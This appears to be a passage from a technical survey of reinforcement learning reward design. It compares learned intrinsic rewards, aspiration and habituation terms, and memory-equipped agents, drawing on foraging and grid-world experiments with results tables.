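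A designer could spend the search effort on adding three yes-or-no entries that record which corridor ends the bird has already visited. Combined with the 15 observations, these give at most 15 × 8 = 120 states. Each planning sweep would take roughly eight times as much work, which is still little on a grid this small. With a correct model and the food reward, the bird could then reach the maximum of 3/26 worms per step.

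The bird would still have to learn its model, but it should no longer get stuck going back to an empty corridor. Once it has found the top corridor empty, it is in a different state from when it first went in. It has never found a worm at the top in that state, so its model gives it no reason to return. It might still settle on a poor search order, and only an experiment could show whether it would.

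The reward itself also takes memory to store, 75 numbers in the original experiment. Sorg acknowledges that his thesis ignores the resources needed to compute the reward, which could include a large memory if the reward depends on the agent's history in a complicated way. He leaves it to future work to compare reward design with putting similar effort into the agent itself or its other settings.

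The answer may depend on the size of the world. Each additional corridor doubles the number of combinations of yes-or-no entries, so 20 corridors would produce more than a million combinations for every observation. A record of when the bird last visited each square grows only in proportion to the number of squares. An equal-budget test with a growing number of corridors would show whether the reward eventually outperforms the small memory, and at how many corridors. A planner that shares experience between similar combinations might keep the small memory ahead at every size.

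## Rewards learned by neural networks, and agents given memory instead

A designer who gives the bird in the corridors a small memory has to know which facts about its past to record. Since 2010, neural networks have made this knowledge less necessary, because a network can learn what to record. A designer can put such a network in the reward or in the agent. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes the second option, in which standard reinforcement learning algorithms train a network to condense past observations and actions into a memory state.

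### A reward network with a memory

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), including Satinder Singh, set out to solve the optimal reward problem. They put the memory in the reward function.

Their policy network takes only the current state as input and outputs a probability for each move. It has no recurrent layer, so it carries nothing from one step to the next except its weights. The reward network has a recurrent layer, an LSTM, which keeps an internal record and updates it at every step. It takes as input all the states, actions and designer rewards of the agent's life so far, and outputs the internal reward from which the policy learns.

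In Zheng and colleagues' first grid world, the policy changes after every eight steps to favour actions that brought a high internal reward. To improve the network that produces this reward, they calculate how a small change in the reward would have altered five successive policy updates and, as a result, the designer's score. A third network estimates how much designer reward the agent will collect in the rest of its life. Training ran 64 lives in parallel and adjusted the reward network 200,000 times, which comes to about 500 million simulated steps.

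This first world, Empty Rooms, has four connected rooms and one invisible goal square. The agent starts every episode in the top-left room and has 100 steps to reach the goal. A life lasts 200 episodes, and the goal stays in the same place throughout a life but changes position from one life to the next.

The learned reward drew an agent to unvisited squares until the agent found the goal, and then drew it back to the goal without further exploration. New agents learned faster with this reward than with the designer reward alone or the designer reward plus a bonus based on visit counts. The count bonus and a curiosity bonus tended to keep agents exploring after they had found the goal. But these bonuses carried nothing over from earlier lives, whereas the reward network had learned from many lives that there is only one goal.

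In 2010 Singh and colleagues supplied the inverse-recency term and searched only for the weights. Zheng and colleagues' network received no visit count or clock and had to work out from the raw history which squares were new, so exploration emerged in a stronger sense than in the 2010 work. The exploration also suited the environment, because the goal stayed in place and the agent could stop searching once it had found it, whereas the bird has to keep searching.

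When the researchers replaced the reward network with one that received only the current step, the agents did much worse. This supports the objection that such a reward helps by supplying the memory the agents lack.

The reward's memory affects the agent's behaviour only by changing the policy's weights, which takes time. In Empty Rooms, the goal stays in one place for a lifetime of up to 20,000 steps, so the policy can learn the route. In the corridors, where a perfect forager finds a worm about every nine steps, a policy updated every eight steps would get only about one update per worm. The bird's planner avoided this delay by looking up the current rewards before each move. Zheng and colleagues show that a reward with memory can also guide an agent that discovers its rewards only after acting, but none of their worlds requires the agent to react as quickly as the bird must.

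In another of their worlds, the agent must change its plan more quickly than in Empty Rooms. A small room contains objects A, B and C, and an episode ends when the agent touches one of them. Their values differ from life to life. A may be very good or very bad, B is never good, and C is never bad. Agents trained with the learned reward went to A and C in the first few episodes and then to whichever had turned out better. This was close to the best strategy the researchers could design by hand. The policy had no record of A's value, so the reward had to carry this information from one episode to the next.

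In a third world, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. The reward network learned to give negative rewards for the agent's usual choice starting a few episodes before each swap, which made the policy more random and helped the agent adapt.

### The same worlds with memory in the policy

Zheng and colleagues also tested RL², which trains a policy with a recurrent network over many lives. RL² did better than agents trained with the learned reward. Its policy could already find its way around at the start of a new life, whereas an agent with the learned reward began by acting randomly. By the end of a life, the two performed about equally well.

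RL²'s head start came from training in earlier lives, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of memory. MAML also passes on a trained policy, but adapts it through weight updates, and it did worse than the learned reward. Training in earlier lives therefore probably does not fully explain RL²'s success.

When the researchers reversed the agent's left and right controls, and its up and down controls, in the room with the three objects, RL² did poorly because its policy depended on the old controls. The learned reward still worked because it depends on where the agent goes, not on which action takes it there. It also helped agents that could move diagonally and agents that used Q-learning, although the researchers had trained it with a different algorithm.

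This reward transferred better than those in Booth and colleagues' retest, perhaps because it guides where an agent goes and does not rely on exact values that suit a particular learning rate. RL² might also have worked with the new controls if it had been trained on several arrangements of them.

### Rewards that depend on expectations and aspirations

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, went back to small grids and a nearly exhaustive search. They wanted to know why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. Their Q-learning agents receive the internal reward

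f = w₁ r + w₂ (r − Q(s, a)) + w₃ (r − ρ).

The designer reward r is 1 on the food square, −1 on poison and 0 elsewhere. The second term models habituation by subtracting the value the agent already expected. The third compares r with an aspiration level ρ. The search sets ρ and the three weights.

The table shows the average designer reward per life for the best agent of each type. In two of the worlds, the agent can stay on the food square and keep eating. In the other two, it moves to a random square after each meal.

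| World | Designer reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| 7 × 7, random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7 × 7, agent can stay, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 13 × 13, random square after each meal | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

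Comparison gives every square without food a negative reward, which encourages exploration in the same way as the small penalty for hunger in the hungry-thirsty world. Comparison and habituation also help the agent give up the old location when the food moves, because they lower the value it learns for the food square, and a lower value takes fewer visits without food to unlearn. With γ = 0.99, a food-reward agent comes to value the food square at about 100. In an example with four squares, comparison reduced this value to 5, and the two terms together reduced it to about 1.

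Unlike the bird, an agent whose food moves every 1,250 steps has time to relearn the food's location and store it in its Q-values. Like the agents in Empty Rooms, it needs to learn quickly and does not need to remember its last few steps.

### The same gains from ordinary settings

With a fixed aspiration level, comparison subtracts a constant from every reward, which has the same effect on Q-learning as raising the initial Q-values. An agent with only the comparison term, ρ = 0.9, and initial values of zero makes the same choices as a food-reward agent with initial values of 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90.

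Dubey and colleagues compared an agent whose reward includes a comparison with an aspiration level to an agent with optimistic initial values, and concluded that comparison is not just a form of optimistic initialization. But in an endless task with a fixed aspiration level, their update rule makes the two agents identical if the initial values match. Any difference between them probably comes from the initial values the researchers tested.

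The habituation term also has a simple equivalent. Collecting the terms in Q(s, a) turns the update into

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(1 + w₂) [ R/(1 + w₂) + γ/(1 + w₂) max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ],

where R = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) r − w₃ρ. This is ordinary Q-learning with a higher learning rate and a lower discount factor. The best agent in the world with moving food had w₂ = 0.1, which lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9. In the larger grid, the best agent with both terms had w₂ = 0.6 and an effective discount factor of about 0.62. Its effective learning rate was 1.12, above the usual maximum of 1.

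The experiment shows that habituation and comparison can speed up learning. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate and the exploration rate while keeping the discount factor fixed. A designer could therefore have obtained the same foragers with the food reward by changing the discount factor, the learning rate and the initial values.

### When comparison stops helping

The gains depend on the aspiration level. If it is below zero, even empty squares are rewarding and the agent has little reason to look for food. If it is too high, every familiar square looks so bad that the agent learns a poor policy.

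An aspiration level that works early in life can also become too high later. In a simplified version of the 13 × 13 grid, the agent returned to its starting area after each meal. Frequent visits made this area look worse and worse to the agent, until it began to avoid the food that would send it back there. Adding habituation prevented this, and lowering the aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through life also helped.

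Dubey and colleagues found further limits in tasks where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with random payoffs. When the options were nearly equally good, agents with a fixed aspiration level earned 4,786, compared with 4,792 for agents given only the designer's reward. When the payoffs drifted constantly, agents with a fixed level earned 30,880, while agents that did not compare rewards to an aspiration level earned 32,220. Agents whose aspiration level rose throughout life earned more than either, 34,610, but the researchers had to search for that schedule too.

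### Foragers with memory and an ordinary food reward

In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) kept the food reward and gave the agent a memory. Their policy network has a 256-unit LSTM layer and also receives the previous action and reward.

The agents move around a three-dimensional world with two patches of food. A patch yields less with every step the agent spends in it, and it refills when the agent enters the other one. The agent has to decide when to leave. According to the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, a forager should leave when the patch's current yield falls to the average yield of the environment, including travel time.

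The 12 trained agents stayed in a patch for an average of 122 steps and then travelled for 58. Like many animals, they stayed longer when the patches were farther apart. On average, they left 15.8 steps later than the optimal time under the theorem. With journeys of 58 steps, leaving 16 steps sooner would raise their intake by less than 2 per cent.

The agents discount future rewards, which makes the next patch less attractive and favours staying. When Wispinski and colleagues included this discount in the calculation, the agents left only 0.9 steps late, with a standard error of 2.8, so their timing was indistinguishable from optimal. The researchers calculated the best leaving time from each agent's own average intake, so an agent that moved slowly between patches could still score well.

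The experiment does not show how much memory contributed to this success. The researchers did not train a memoryless agent for comparison, and each patch's colour showed how much food it was currently yielding. Memory could still help an agent estimate the average yield, because the distance between patches varied from episode to episode.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, measured the effect of memory by varying how much the agent had. Their agent is a three-billion-parameter language model trained to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent observations, actions and rewards. It has to reach a goal on a grid with holes and earns more for getting there faster. Each grid lasts 30 episodes on average, so what the agent learns in one episode can help in later ones.

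The agent received no bonus for exploring. On a scale where random movement scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, its score depended heavily on the length of the record, measured in the tokens that the model reads:

| Length of the record (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.047 |
| 64 | −0.001 |

Even the longest record did not help when the grid lasted for only one episode on average, and the score fell to −0.05. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that an agent can learn to explore from the task reward alone if it has memory and its world repeats.

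This agent learned from records of random moves, so it did not have to find the goal itself during training. The researchers also filled its memory with random moves before each test. The experiment shows that an agent with memory can learn when to explore, but the researchers supplied the exploration it learned from.

### Exploration bonuses for agents with and without memory

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) combined the two remedies in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. They trained agents with five types of memory network and a memoryless agent, each with and without a bonus for exploring.

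One of their worlds is much like the corridors. The agent has to follow an invisible path to a goal. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same until the episode ends, so the agent can succeed by remembering where it went wrong. In one version, each wrong step also brings a penalty of 1/128, which doesn't change the best possible policy.

The table shows how often some of the agents reached the goal. E3B is a bonus for observations that differ from those the agent has already made in the same episode.

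| Agent's memory network | Goal reward | Goal reward and E3B | Goal reward with penalty | Goal reward with penalty, and E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LSTM | 14% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| RetNet | 16% | 56% | 0% | 55% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% | 0% | 58% |

Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that exploration and memory complement each other and that neither can replace the other. They gave every agent the same bonus at the same strength and did not search for one that suited the memoryless agent. Their conclusion therefore need not contradict the result for the bird, whose reward for neglected actions worked without memory in its state.

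The bonus also changed the policy only during training. In tests, the agent followed a fixed policy and always took its preferred action. A fixed policy would trap the memoryless bird too, whereas the inverse-recency term kept changing the bird's plans while it foraged. The 2026 results show that a bonus applied only in training is a poor substitute for memory, but they do not test a reward that keeps changing the agent's plans during the test, as the bird's did.

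### Which limits remain once the agent has memory

Memory can remove the limitation that made the bird fail, and a network can learn what to record if the designer can provide enough varied experience. An internal reward is still an option when the designer cannot change the agent or wants to use the same reward for agents with different controls.

In the penalty experiment, all five types of memory network failed completely when wrong steps slightly reduced the reward. The agents learned to stay on squares they knew to be safe, so they never gathered the information that their memory could have stored. Adding the E3B bonus brought most of them back to about the success rate they had reached with the bonus and no penalty. Agents with memory can therefore still explore too little during learning, and an internal reward can help them explore more.

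Discounting also limits agents that have memory. Wispinski and colleagues' agents stayed in patches too long because they valued later food less than the designer did. A small penalty for each step in a patch might have made them leave sooner. A higher discount factor would be a more direct remedy, and the agents with higher discount factors did leave closer to the best time.

Agents with memory still need a reward that suits them and their task. When Malegaonkar and colleagues rewarded agents for each step of progress along the invisible path, the RetNet agent reached the goal 75 per cent of the time. Adding the E3B bonus reduced this to 61 per cent. NovelD, a bonus that rewards only first visits, barely changed the RetNet agent's success rate but raised the GatedDeltaNet agent's from 67 to 82 per cent.
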